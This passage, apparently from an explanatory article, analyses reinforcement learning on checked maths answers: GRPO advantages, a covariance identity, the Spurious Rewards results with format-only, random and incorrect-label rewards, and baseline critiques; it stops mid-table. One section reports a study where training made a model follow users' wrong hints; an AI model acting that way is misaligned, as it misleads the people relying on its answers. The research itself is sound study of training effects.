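# Format-only and incorrect-label rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning

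## Training on checked answers, and the experiment that replaced the check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer, and the training algorithm makes solutions that passed more likely in future. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for the last stage of its openly published training recipe. Mathematics is the usual test subject because many maths questions have a single short answer that a program can easily compare with the reference.

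*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correctness check with rewards that had little or no apparent connection to correctness. A popular open model trained with these rewards still gained 14 to 24 percentage points on a standard maths test. This result challenges the obvious explanation of why training on checked answers works, which is that the reward carries information about which solutions are right.

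One substitute for the check was a format-only reward, given whenever the output followed a convention (here, putting something in a box), whatever the answer was. Another was an incorrect-label reward, given when the output matched an answer that the researchers chose because they judged it wrong. Unlike the format-only reward, which contains no information about the answer, the incorrect-label reward contains information that appears misleading.

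### From a question to an update

A round of training starts with a question, such as the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model samples several complete responses, called rollouts, which differ because it draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its predicted probabilities. In a step called answer extraction, a program looks for a final answer in each rollout, usually inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that the model is instructed to put around its answer. If the extracted answer matches the reference answer, 3√13, the rollout gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make some rollouts more probable and others less.

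A rollout that reaches the correct answer, 3√13, but never boxes it can score 0, just like one that reaches the wrong answer, 7. Benchmarks usually grade the same way, so results tables report measured accuracy, the share of responses that the grading program marks correct. To count, a response needs a correct answer that the program can extract.

Most studies of these rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same question. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

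$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the rollout receives that same number. A positive advantage pushes the rollout's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 15 of the 16 are correct, each correct rollout has only +0.26, while the lone wrong one has −3.87. The rarer outcome always gets the bigger push per rollout.

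If all 16 rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation, and the advantage is zero by convention. The group then contributes nothing to the update, whether the model solved the question every time or never, because GRPO uses only reward differences within a group. Shao and colleagues tested the extreme case by giving every rollout in every group a reward of 0, and the model's accuracy did not change.

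GRPO also uses clipping to restrain its updates. The algorithm makes several updates from each batch of rollouts, and it stops pushing a token's probability up or down once the ratio of the new probability to the old one passes a set limit in that direction. Shao and colleagues used an upper limit of 1.2 and a lower limit of 0.8. Many versions of GRPO also add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the one that training started from.

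### Signal, scaffolding and a covariance

A score can rise after RLVR because the reward contained signal, meaning information about whether an answer is correct. It can also rise because of scaffolding, meaning anything that raises the score without such information, such as boxing the answer habitually, stopping properly instead of rambling, or solving problems in a style that happens to suit the model. Scaffolding is useful because it can teach a model to finish its answers, but a gain from scaffolding is not evidence that the reward gave the model any information about mathematics.

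Even with an informative reward, reinforcement learning may teach a model less than the word "training" suggests. *DeepSeekMath* reports that it improved the majority answer among k samples but left pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, unchanged. This suggests that training increased how often the model gave correct answers it could already produce, an effect researchers call elicitation.

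A simple identity helps separate the effect of the reward signal from the effect of the rest of the training setup. For a single question, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, let r(y) be the reward for that response, and let m(y) be 1 if the grading program marks it correct and 0 if not. The model's measured accuracy on the question is the average of m over its responses.

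Now idealise the training algorithm as a natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change, instead of by how much the parameters change. For a model that can set the probability of each response freely, one such step has a simple form, which *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives: multiply each response's probability by the exponential of (step size × value), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With a single question and a single reward at the end, the value is just the reward. Shrink the step and, up to a constant for the learning rate, this becomes

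$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where r̄ is the average reward. A response grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. Biologists know this as the replicator equation, and *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives it as the leading term for a natural policy gradient on a simple choice among actions. Multiply both sides by m(y) and add up over all responses. The left side becomes the rate of change of measured accuracy. The right side becomes the average of r times m, minus the average of r times the average of m, which is the definition of a covariance:

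$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[m]}{dt} = \mathrm{Cov}(r, m)$$

So, in the ideal case, measured accuracy rises exactly when reward and measured correctness have positive covariance across the model's own responses. If the reward is the correctness check itself, r equals m and the covariance is the variance of m, which is p(1 − p) at accuracy p. This variance is largest when the model answers the question correctly half the time and zero when it always or never does, consistent with the groups of equal rewards above. If the reward is a coin flip, the covariance is zero and accuracy should not change on average.

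A reward can covary positively with m just by favouring responses that the program can read, because m requires an extractable answer. A positive covariance therefore doesn't prove that the reward carries signal.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a more general form of the result. In one training step, the average of any trait of a model's outputs changes by the covariance between the trait and ω, the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that depends only on the text, the equation is exact for any training algorithm. The idealisation comes only from replacing ω, which reflects everything the algorithm did, with r, which reflects only what the researchers asked for.

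They also checked the equation on a small Qwen model trained with a GRPO-style method on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training question came with a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on whether it agreed with the hint. The trait was the model's tendency to follow a wrong hint, and estimates of its change from the covariance closely tracked the measured change. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation, because following hints had coincided with correct answers often enough during training to be reinforced.

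The version with r in it has real limits:

- It describes one question at a time, and benchmarks test questions that the model did not train on.
- It assumes that the model can move each response's probability independently. A real model has one set of parameters for everything, so an update on a geometry question also changes what the model writes about algebra.
- It leaves out clipping, and it leaves out the luck of drawing 16 rollouts instead of all possible ones.
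- GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the speed on each question.
- GRPO does not use a natural gradient either. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient ascent gives something close to the replicator equation but not quite the same.

The identity is best used to predict direction. When a result contradicts that prediction, the cause is probably something the identity leaves out.

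### Five rewards for the same model

Shao and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba specialised for mathematics. They chose it for its strong starting ability and because a lot of earlier RLVR research had used it. For comparison, they trained models from Llama 3, Meta's family of general-purpose open models, and OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI's family of models with public training data. Those models mostly did not improve with the faulty rewards.

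All the tests used competition-style mathematics. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from the larger MATH benchmark, across subjects such as algebra and number theory. AMC consists of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is much harder and has 30 questions a year. The researchers scored one response per question on MATH-500 and averaged over eight attempts on AMC and AIME.

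The training questions came from DeepScaleR, a public collection of maths problems with reference answers. The model produced 16 rollouts for each question. Each batch contained 64 questions, or 1,024 rollouts, and the researchers updated the model after every 128 rollouts, for eight updates per batch. They left out the KL penalty, partly to avoid having to separate its effect from that of the reward. A run took about a day on eight GPUs, so other groups could repeat it.

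They then trained the model separately with each of five rewards. Each reward scored a response as either 0 or 1, and the five differed only in the rule for giving a 1.

The ground-truth reward is ordinary RLVR. For the majority-vote reward, the researchers had the model answer each training question 64 times before training and used its most common answer as the label throughout, whether or not it was correct. The format reward went to any response with at least one non-empty \boxed{}. Since the prompt already asked for a box, this rewarded the model for following an instruction. The random reward was decided by a coin flip for each rollout, regardless of its content.

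The incorrect-label reward took the most preparation. The researchers started from the majority-vote labels, kept only the questions where the majority answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for matching that wrong answer. They chose these labels because the model was likely to give them as answers. If a label never matched any of the model's answers, every answer in a group would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing. Because of this selection, the run used a different set of questions from the others. The researchers used DeepScaleR's reference answers to decide which answers were wrong, so any error in the references could put a correct answer among the incorrect labels.

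Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 training steps the results were these:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | +29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 | 76.5% |
| Format | Any non-empty box | +13.8 | 63.2% |
| Incorrect label | A common answer judged wrong | +24.1 | 73.5% |
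| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 | 70.8% |

The gains in the table are not what the identity would suggest. The covariance is zero for a coin flip, yet the coin flip produced about three quarters of the ground-truth gain. The covariance is negative for a wrong label, because no response can match it and also be marked correct, but incorrect labels produced more than four fifths of the ground-truth gain. The format reward produced the smallest gain, even though a positive covariance would be unsurprising for it.

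The format reward's last place depends on when accuracy is measured. In a separate breakdown of the same model at step 150, Shao and colleagues report 71.4% accuracy for the format reward, against 63.2% at step 300. Over the same period, accuracy with the random reward rose from 65.0% to 70.8%, while the other three barely changed. The format reward therefore raised accuracy fairly quickly and then seems to have lost part of the gain, while the random reward worked more slowly. Ranking the faulty rewards by final accuracy alone would be misleading. (The final figures are smoothed over ten steps and the earlier ones may not be, but that is unlikely to account for 8 points.) On 500 questions, a score near 70% also has a sampling error of about 2 points, so gains of 24.1 and 21.4 points are hard to tell apart.

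The measured gain also depends on the starting score. The 49.4% comes from the model's default prompt, and Shao and colleagues report that the same untrained model scores higher with other prompts.

The figures for the format and incorrect-label rewards have also changed between versions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in a critique of several papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, quote an earlier summary that gave +16.4 for format and +24.6 for incorrect labels. The table uses the figures from the full paper of June 2025. The abstract that Shao and colleagues revised in February 2026 keeps the figures for the random and ground-truth rewards but drops the other two. In June 2025 they hypothesised that reinforcement learning was bringing out useful habits from the model's earlier training, above all writing solutions as Python code, and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the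 2026 abstract they propose clipping as the explanation for the random reward's gains and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The machine-learning conference ICML accepted *Spurious Rewards* in 2026, and the paper's lay summary there recommends that researchers run faulty rewards as a routine control.

### The other tests

The June 2025 text gives AMC gains of 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points for the format, incorrect-label and random rewards. These figures are identical to the MATH-500 gains, almost certainly because of a copying error, so they are unusable. The paper does report more generally that all five rewards raised AMC scores too. Its separate AMC figure for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is still usable. That model gained only 4.9 points from random rewards, which took more than 100 steps to show any effect.

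AIME is more informative because there are two years of it. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from the ground-truth reward, 10.3 from the format reward and 10.2 from each of the incorrect-label and random rewards. The pattern is similar to that on MATH-500, with the faulty rewards here producing about two thirds of the gain from the ground-truth reward.

On AIME 2025, by contrast, the ground-truth reward was clearly ahead, and the other four rewards produced changes ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. The questions were written after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study, so none of the models could have trained on them. Shao and colleagues speculate that the 2025 questions are further from what Qwen learned in its original training, so faulty rewards, which mostly bring out what the model already learned, help less.

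That reading fits the numbers and is what one would expect if only the ground-truth reward carried much signal, but it rests on very few questions. Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so 10 points on the 2024 test are equivalent to three extra correct answers. On the 2025 test, the best of the other rewards gained the equivalent of between one and two.

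## What a format-only reward teaches

The format reward is the easiest of Shao and colleagues' substitute rewards to explain. A model that learns to write extractable answers can score higher without getting better at solving problems. How much it can gain this way depends on how often it followed the answer format before training.

### What counts as format

A format-only reward f is 1 if the response follows a given formatting convention and 0 if not. Versions differ in how strict the convention is.

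Shao and colleagues used a loose format reward that required only one or more non-empty \boxed{} expressions. A response that boxes a 7 halfway through and then stops without finishing earns the full reward. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) also required the box to contain valid mathematics, which they checked with SymPy, a symbolic algebra library. An equation such as x² + 12y = 1 passes, while an empty box or the garbled expression "x +* 2" fails. The check still ignores whether the answer is correct, so a boxed 7 passes even when the correct answer is 3√13.

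In other conventions, the model writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, a design that Xin and colleagues trace to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) also penalizes any text after the tags, which discourages the model from continuing after it has answered.

Xin and colleagues also tried a format reward with a length term. Let x be the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, and p the preferred fraction, 0.5 by default. The length term is

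$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \frac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x \le p \\ 1 - 2\left(\frac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > p \end{cases}$$

The length term rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A well-formatted response earns 1 plus this term, so its reward is 2 at best and 0 at the maximum length. A badly formatted response earns at most 0, whatever its length.

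### Format as a bonus

Training recipes often include a format reward, but usually as a bonus on top of a correctness reward, so their gains are weak evidence of what format alone does. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and format a weight of 0.1. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives 1.0 for a correct answer and up to 0.75 for format, keeping the format bonus smaller so that training does not favor tidy output over correct answers.

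Under GRPO, though, a format bonus with a small weight can still have a large influence. On questions the model never solves, the bonus acts as a full-strength format-only reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Suppose all 16 rollouts for a question are wrong and half of them are well formatted. With a weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, the same as under a format-only reward.

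A format bonus or penalty can also do harm. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that answers questions by searching repeatedly while keeping a short running memory. In one version, they ended the turn and deducted a point whenever the agent misused its tags. That version learned faster but ended with a lower score, 0.466 against 0.709 without the penalty, on tasks with two questions worth a point each. It also wrote less, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the penalty made the agent settle on short, valid outputs before exploring better ways of reasoning. The agent also learned to use the tags without any format reward, because an answer outside them scored nothing.

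### Two factors in one score

Measured accuracy is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{marked correct}) = P(\text{extractable}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{extractable})$$

In a hypothetical example, a model writes an extractable answer 70% of the time, and 70% of those answers are correct, so its measured accuracy is 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%. If training raises the extraction rate to 95% and changes nothing else, measured accuracy rises to 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%, a gain of 17.5 points with no improvement in reasoning.

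The example assumes that the newly extractable answers are right as often as the others. If they were all wrong, the score would stay at 49%, and if they were all right, it would reach 74%. A score near the low end is plausible, because a response without a boxed answer may be one where the model's reasoning went wrong.

Shao and colleagues report that, with the default prompt, 78.9% of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 responses were parsable and 49.4% were marked correct, so about 62.6% of the parsable answers were correct. If every response had been parsable and the same share of them correct, the model would have scored 62.6%, close to the 63.2% that the format-reward run reached at step 300. But the run had reached 71.4% at step 150. Even if every unparsable response had contained a correct answer, counting them all would have raised the untrained model's score only to 70.5%,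 so some other improvement probably occurred during the run and was later lost.

The extraction rate also didn't determine the score in Shao and colleagues' comparison of prompts. A prompt with detailed formatting instructions made 93.1% of responses parsable and gave 61.6% accuracy, while a passage of meaningless placeholder Latin gave 68.8% accuracy with only 84.1% parsable.

### Why the direct gain runs out

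The covariance identity from the previous section gives the direct effect of a format reward on measured accuracy. If the program can read only answers that meet the convention, every response that it marks correct (m = 1) also has f = 1, so f times m is just m. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f, m) = P(m) - P(f)\,P(m) = P(m)\,\bigl(1 - P(f)\bigr)$$

This is positive as long as the model sometimes breaks the convention and sometimes gets credit for a correct answer. It falls to zero as compliance approaches 100%.

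In the invented example, the format reward's covariance with correctness starts at 0.49 × 0.30 = 0.147 and falls to 0.665 × 0.05 = 0.033 once compliance reaches 95%. For a ground-truth reward, it falls only from 0.250 to 0.223. The format reward therefore pushes accuracy up 59% as strongly as the ground-truth reward at the start, but only 15% as strongly at the end.

By the same identity, compliance grows at the rate P(f)(1 − P(f)). Measured accuracy grows in the same proportion because all compliant responses earn the same reward, whether or not they are correct. The ratio of measured accuracy to compliance is the accuracy among extractable answers, so in the ideal case a format-only reward raises the extraction rate on each question without changing that accuracy.

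Sampling in groups further weakens the training signal from a format-only reward. At 95% compliance, 44% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no formatting failures, and at 99% compliance, 85% contain none. Every rollout in these groups gets the same reward, so the groups contribute nothing to the update.

The derivation fails when the rewarded format differs from the one the grader needs. *Structure Over Scale* removes the reasoning tags before searching for a boxed answer, so learning to write those tags does not by itself make an answer easier to extract.

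### What else can change

A boxed answer usually comes at the end of a solution, so rewarding boxes also favours whatever helps a response reach its end. Several side effects are plausible, and each would leave a trace in the outputs:

- The model may stop properly. More responses would end soon after the final box, and fewer would run on into unrelated text.
- It may repeat itself less. Shao and colleagues tested this habit directly, with a reward of 1 for any response in which no string occurred more than 10 times. Both sizes of Qwen2.5-Math that they trained improved on MATH-500 and AMC, while other models gained little or got worse.
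- Fewer responses may hit the length limit. The share of truncated outputs would fall, probably most on questions that need long solutions.
- The model may follow the prompt more closely. A clearer prompt should then reproduce much of the gain without any training.
- It may move to a solving style that suits it better, such as code reasoning. Accuracy among extractable answers would then rise, which better formatting alone cannot achieve.

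### Training on format and length without answers

Xin and colleagues ran the most complete test of format rewards. They trained models with GRPO, rewarding correctness, format alone, or format and length, with 128 questions per batch and 8 responses per question. The questions came from DeepScaleR or the MATH training set. They evaluated the models on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

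The runs made one update per batch, so there was almost nothing to clip. A format-and-length run with clipping turned off still averaged 55.0%, compared with 56.8% with it on. These gains therefore don't depend on clipping, even if gains from random rewards do.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format-only and correctness runs improved at almost the same rate for the first 15 updates, which used fewer than 2,000 questions. By then, they had made about 85% of their total gain. Early outputs were highly repetitive, partly because the model wrote one \boxed after another, but this also cleared up within 15 steps. The format-only run had barely improved further after 100 steps, as expected from the shrinking covariance.

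These are the average scores over the three tests, in per cent, after training on DeepScaleR:

| Model | Before | Correctness | Format only | Format and length | Format-only gain as a share of correctness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 77% |
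| OctoThinker-8B (Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 44% |

The plateau made little difference for the 7B Qwen model, which ended only 1.4 points lower with the format reward than with the correctness reward. DeepSeek-Math-7B is an extreme case, rising from 1.0% on MATH-500 before training to 27.4% after format-only training. It could almost certainly solve many of the problems already but was failing to deliver the answers. Mathstral, by contrast, went from 51.4% to only 52.0% on MATH-500 with the format reward but reached 61.8% with the correctness reward, so checking correctness clearly helped that model.

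The length term helped most of the models, but the evidence that it can beat ground-truth training is weaker than the averages suggest. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat correctness training by two questions on AIME, two on AMC and eleven on MATH-500. Xin and colleagues also say that it reaches over 90% of correctness training's performance in every model family, but they are comparing final scores. Measured by gains, it reached 85% on OctoThinker and 88% on Mathstral. The shape of the length term also matters. When they combined the correctness reward with one that simply grew with length, 52.9% of responses hit the length limit by step 54 and accuracy collapsed.

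A separate comparison on MATH-500, which used sampling at a temperature of 0.6 instead of greedy decoding, provides measured values for the two-factor split. Xin and colleagues report how often the format was valid and how often the answer was correct. The last column, added here, divides the correct-answer rate by the valid-format rate.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Valid format | Correct answer | Correct among valid |
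|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| GRPO, format only | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| GRPO, correctness | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

If valid format is a fair proxy for whether an answer can be extracted, the higher extraction rate accounts for about 6.4 points of the format-only run's 8.4-point gain, or three quarters. For the correctness run, it accounts for 5.4 of 12.3 points, a little under half. Both runs taught the model to present its answers, but the correctness run improved the answers themselves much more. The split is rough and comes from a single model, but it is close to what the derivation predicts.

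The untrained model scores 61.7% here, well above the 50.8% it got with greedy decoding. The gain from format training is correspondingly smaller, 8.4 points instead of 21.8, which shows how much a measured gain can depend on the starting score.

The format gain did not require reinforcement learning. Xin and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own responses that had valid format, and it reached 71.3%, slightly above the format-only GRPO run. Training it to imitate prewritten reference solutions lowered accuracy to 51.3%. The gain seems to have come from training on the model's own well-formatted outputs.

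They interpret the gains as elicitation. With 64 attempts per question, the untrained model already solved 94.0% of MATH-500 and 92.8% of AMC, and no reward changed those figures by more than 2.4 points. But scores that high leave little room for improvement. On AIME, which left more room, correctness training raised pass@64 from 63.3% to 73.3%, while format-only training raised it to 66.7%, two questions fewer than correctness training.

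Xin and colleagues also tested on questions less likely to have appeared in the model's earlier training data. On AIME 2025, the format-only and correctness runs both rose from one correct answer out of 30 to five. This is more encouraging for format rewards than Shao and colleagues' result on the same test, but it comes from a single greedy attempt at each question.

### A format-only control for a confidence reward

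A format-only run is also useful as a control for other rewards. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed RENT, which rewards a model for being confident, that is, for concentrating its predicted probabilities on few tokens. To check that RENT was not just teaching models to box their answers, they trained the same models with a binary format reward.

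All six models were "instruct" versions, already trained to follow instructions. The tests were MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and GPQA (advanced multiple-choice science questions). Prabhudesai and colleagues wanted to study adaptation at test time, so for every test except GSM8K they trained the models on the test questions themselves, without the answers.

| Model (instruct versions) | MATH-500 before | After format only | After RENT | Mean format-only gain, five tests | Mean RENT gain, five tests |
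|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.8% | +1.8 | +5.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 49.6% | 53.3% | 54.8% | +3.8 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.8% | 55.8% | 59.7% | +1.6 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 74.4% | 75.6% | 81.0% | +2.2 | +4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% | +2.5 | +7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.4% | 87.3% | 88.2% | +4.6 | +7.1 |

RENT beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and test, so formatting does not explain most of its effect. The format reward raised MATH-500 scores by 0.3 to 3.9 points, far less than the 13.8 points that Shao and colleagues found for the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This fits the covariance formula, since a model that already follows instructions has little room to improve at following the format.

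The largest format-only gain was on GPQA, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 22.5% to 34.0%. Llama started at 20.6% and Mistral at 17.9%. All three models started below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the graders probably failed to find an answer in many responses.

But even these small gains may not come from the format reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a coin-flip reward. That run and the format run both scored 77.4% on MATH-500 and 15.6% on AIME, and they differed by at most 0.4 points on the other three tests. The gains are more likely to come from something the two runs share, such as how they were scored or how their checkpoints were chosen, than from anything specific to format.

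### Extraction before and after ordinary RLVR

The correctness reward also teaches format. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much this contributes to the scores of published models. Lyu scored the same outputs from models trained by RLVR on mathematics and from their base models twice, once with answer extractors copied from public code and once with a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text.

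The main result comes from multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. In four pairs of 7B models, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher than the base models with the public extractors, but only 4.0 points higher with the more tolerant extractor. Across the four pairs, 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. The share was 77% when independent language models read the responses without seeing the answer key. Among outputs with a readable answer, 26.6% of the base models' outputs contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. In a 32B pair trained with a different recipe, however, format explained almost none of the gain.

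Gains on unfamiliar tests are hard to interpret without knowing how often the grader could extract an answer from the model's output. Xin and colleagues report that their format-and-length model, trained only on mathematics, went from 27.5% to 57.6% on CruxEval, a test of predicting what a program outputs. Some of that gain could come from better reasoning and some from answers that were easier to extract.

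On MATH-500 and GSM8K, Lyu found almost no format gain with extractors that read only the box. Both the base and the trained models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that the tolerant extractor could find. These percentages leave out responses in which no answer could be found, so they are compatible with Shao and colleagues' figure of 21% unparsable responses. Base models probably fail to give a parsable answer to a maths problem mostly because they loop, run out of space or never reach a conclusion, not because they write the answer somewhere else. If so, a more tolerant extractor would recover few of those responses, whereas training that gets the model to finish could recover many.

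## Whether the gain is only a repaired measurement

Like more tolerant answer extraction, a better prompt or better sampling settings can raise a model's score without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in May 2025 that several widely read reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had left these improvements out of the starting score and then credited them to training.

### The argument

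The essay looks at seven papers, and its reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The papers scored their starting models too low.
2. Better prompts, better parsing and better sampling settings recover much of the gap without any training.
3. An improvement that anyone can get without training is not an improvement in reasoning.
4. So the reported gains do not show that the models reason better.

Chandak and colleagues identified the low starting scores by comparing each paper's figure with Alibaba's published results or with those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which re-evaluated many reasoning models in one standard setup. *Spurious Rewards* reports a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while *A Sober Look* reports 64.3%. Prabhu is an author of both the essay and *A Sober Look*, but the higher figure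 does not depend on him, since two other reinforcement learning papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, report 64.8% and 63.6% for the same untrained model.

Chandak and colleagues have ordinary fixes in mind: asking for the answer in the right format, parsing it properly, using the recommended temperature, allowing the same output length, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). They found that in quite a few of the seven papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. They admit that comparing a trained model without examples to an untrained one with examples is not fully fair, but argue that a method advertised as improving reasoning should at least beat a baseline that needs no training.

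Shao and colleagues would probably accept much of the third premise, since they too think that training brought out abilities the model already had. They disagree with the essay about how hard those abilities were to bring out. If changing the prompt has the same effect, the training result is much less interesting. The essay's conclusion is only that the size of the improvement is unclear, not that there was no improvement, which is milder than its reputation as a takedown suggests.

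### Subtracting a higher start

Starting the model at 64.3% instead of 49.4% takes 14.9 points off every gain on MATH-500:

| Reward | Score at step 150 | Score at step 300 | Final gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3%, step 150 | Gain over 64.3%, step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 78.5% | +29.1 | +13.9 | +14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.1 | +12.2 |
| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | +13.8 | +7.1 | −1.1 |
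| Incorrect label | 73.6% | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.3 | +9.2 |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | +21.4 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Other groups scored the untrained model about as high as it scored after 300 steps of training with the format reward, so the format reward's final gain disappears when measured from their baseline. Incorrect-label training still ends 9 points above that baseline, so the higher baseline accounts for well over half of its gain, but not all of it.

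The result for format rewards depends on when the run stopped. At step 150, the format run was 7 points above the higher baseline, while the random-reward run showed no gain over it. Someone reading only those scores would have concluded that the critique explains the gain from random rewards but not the gain from format rewards.

The claim that incorrect labels work nearly as well as correct ones also depends partly on the baseline. Measured from 49.4%, incorrect-label training achieved 83% of the gain from ground-truth rewards, and random rewards achieved 74%. Measured from 64.3%, those shares fall to 65% and 46%.

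Poor extraction alone can't explain the incorrect-label result, because the run ended above 70.5%, the most the untrained model could have scored with perfect extraction. The rest of the critique must therefore depend on prompts and sampling, which change what the model writes.

### Would a better evaluation lift the trained models too?

The subtraction above is flawed, as a reader of the essay soon pointed out, because the trained scores come from one evaluation setup and the higher starting score from another. The better setup might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, in which case the original gains would be intact. Testing this requires scoring both models with the same setup.

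The essay agreed that this would be ideal, but it could compare only published numbers because the papers had apparently not released their trained models. It asked future papers to release both the models and the individual outputs behind each score.

The same reader found 49% believable, because Alibaba's report gives the untrained model only 55.4% with four worked examples. The authors replied, correctly, that the 55.4% is for the full MATH benchmark and not for MATH-500, but that probably doesn't fully explain the gap between 55.4% and 64.3%. If the 500 problems are a fair sample of the full benchmark, chance should rarely move the score by more than about 4 points, and the gap is about 9.

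A uniform lift of 15 points is unlikely for a different reason. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested three released models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on checked answers:

| Model, all in the same setup | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 64.3% |
| LIMR | 76.5% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 82.9% |

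The ground-truth run in *Spurious Rewards* reached 78.5% in its own setup, within the range of the three comparable models. Adding 14.9 points would put it at 93.4%, far above all of them and 10 points above Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. So the better setup seems to help the untrained model a lot and models trained on correct answers very little. On this evidence, about half of the 29-point ground-truth gain came from a low starting score, and the other half, 12 to 15 points, remains when both models are evaluated the same way.

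The evidence for the faulty rewards is only indirect. The same uniform increase would bring the incorrect-label model to 88.4%, which is hard to believe, but an increase of a few points is quite possible. The format model's score could rise more, since a better evaluation may avoid some of the failures counted in its final 63.2%.

The original obstacle may no longer exist, because the Spurious Rewards team (Shao and colleagues) has since posted a link to models on its project page. But no published study seems to have rescored the models trained with format or incorrect-label rewards alongside the untrained one. The closest work is by Lyu, who rescored models trained on correct answers from SimpleRL-Zoo and two related releases. Lyu knew of no earlier study that had measured how much of a released model's gain came from the extractor.

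### One untrained model, scores from 0 to 69

Whether a starting score is too low depends on which prompt counts as the proper one, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the model before reinforcement learning with several templates, the fixed text that a program puts around each question. They used greedy decoding and allowed up to 3,000 tokens.

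| What surrounds the question | MATH-500 | AMC | Average of five maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
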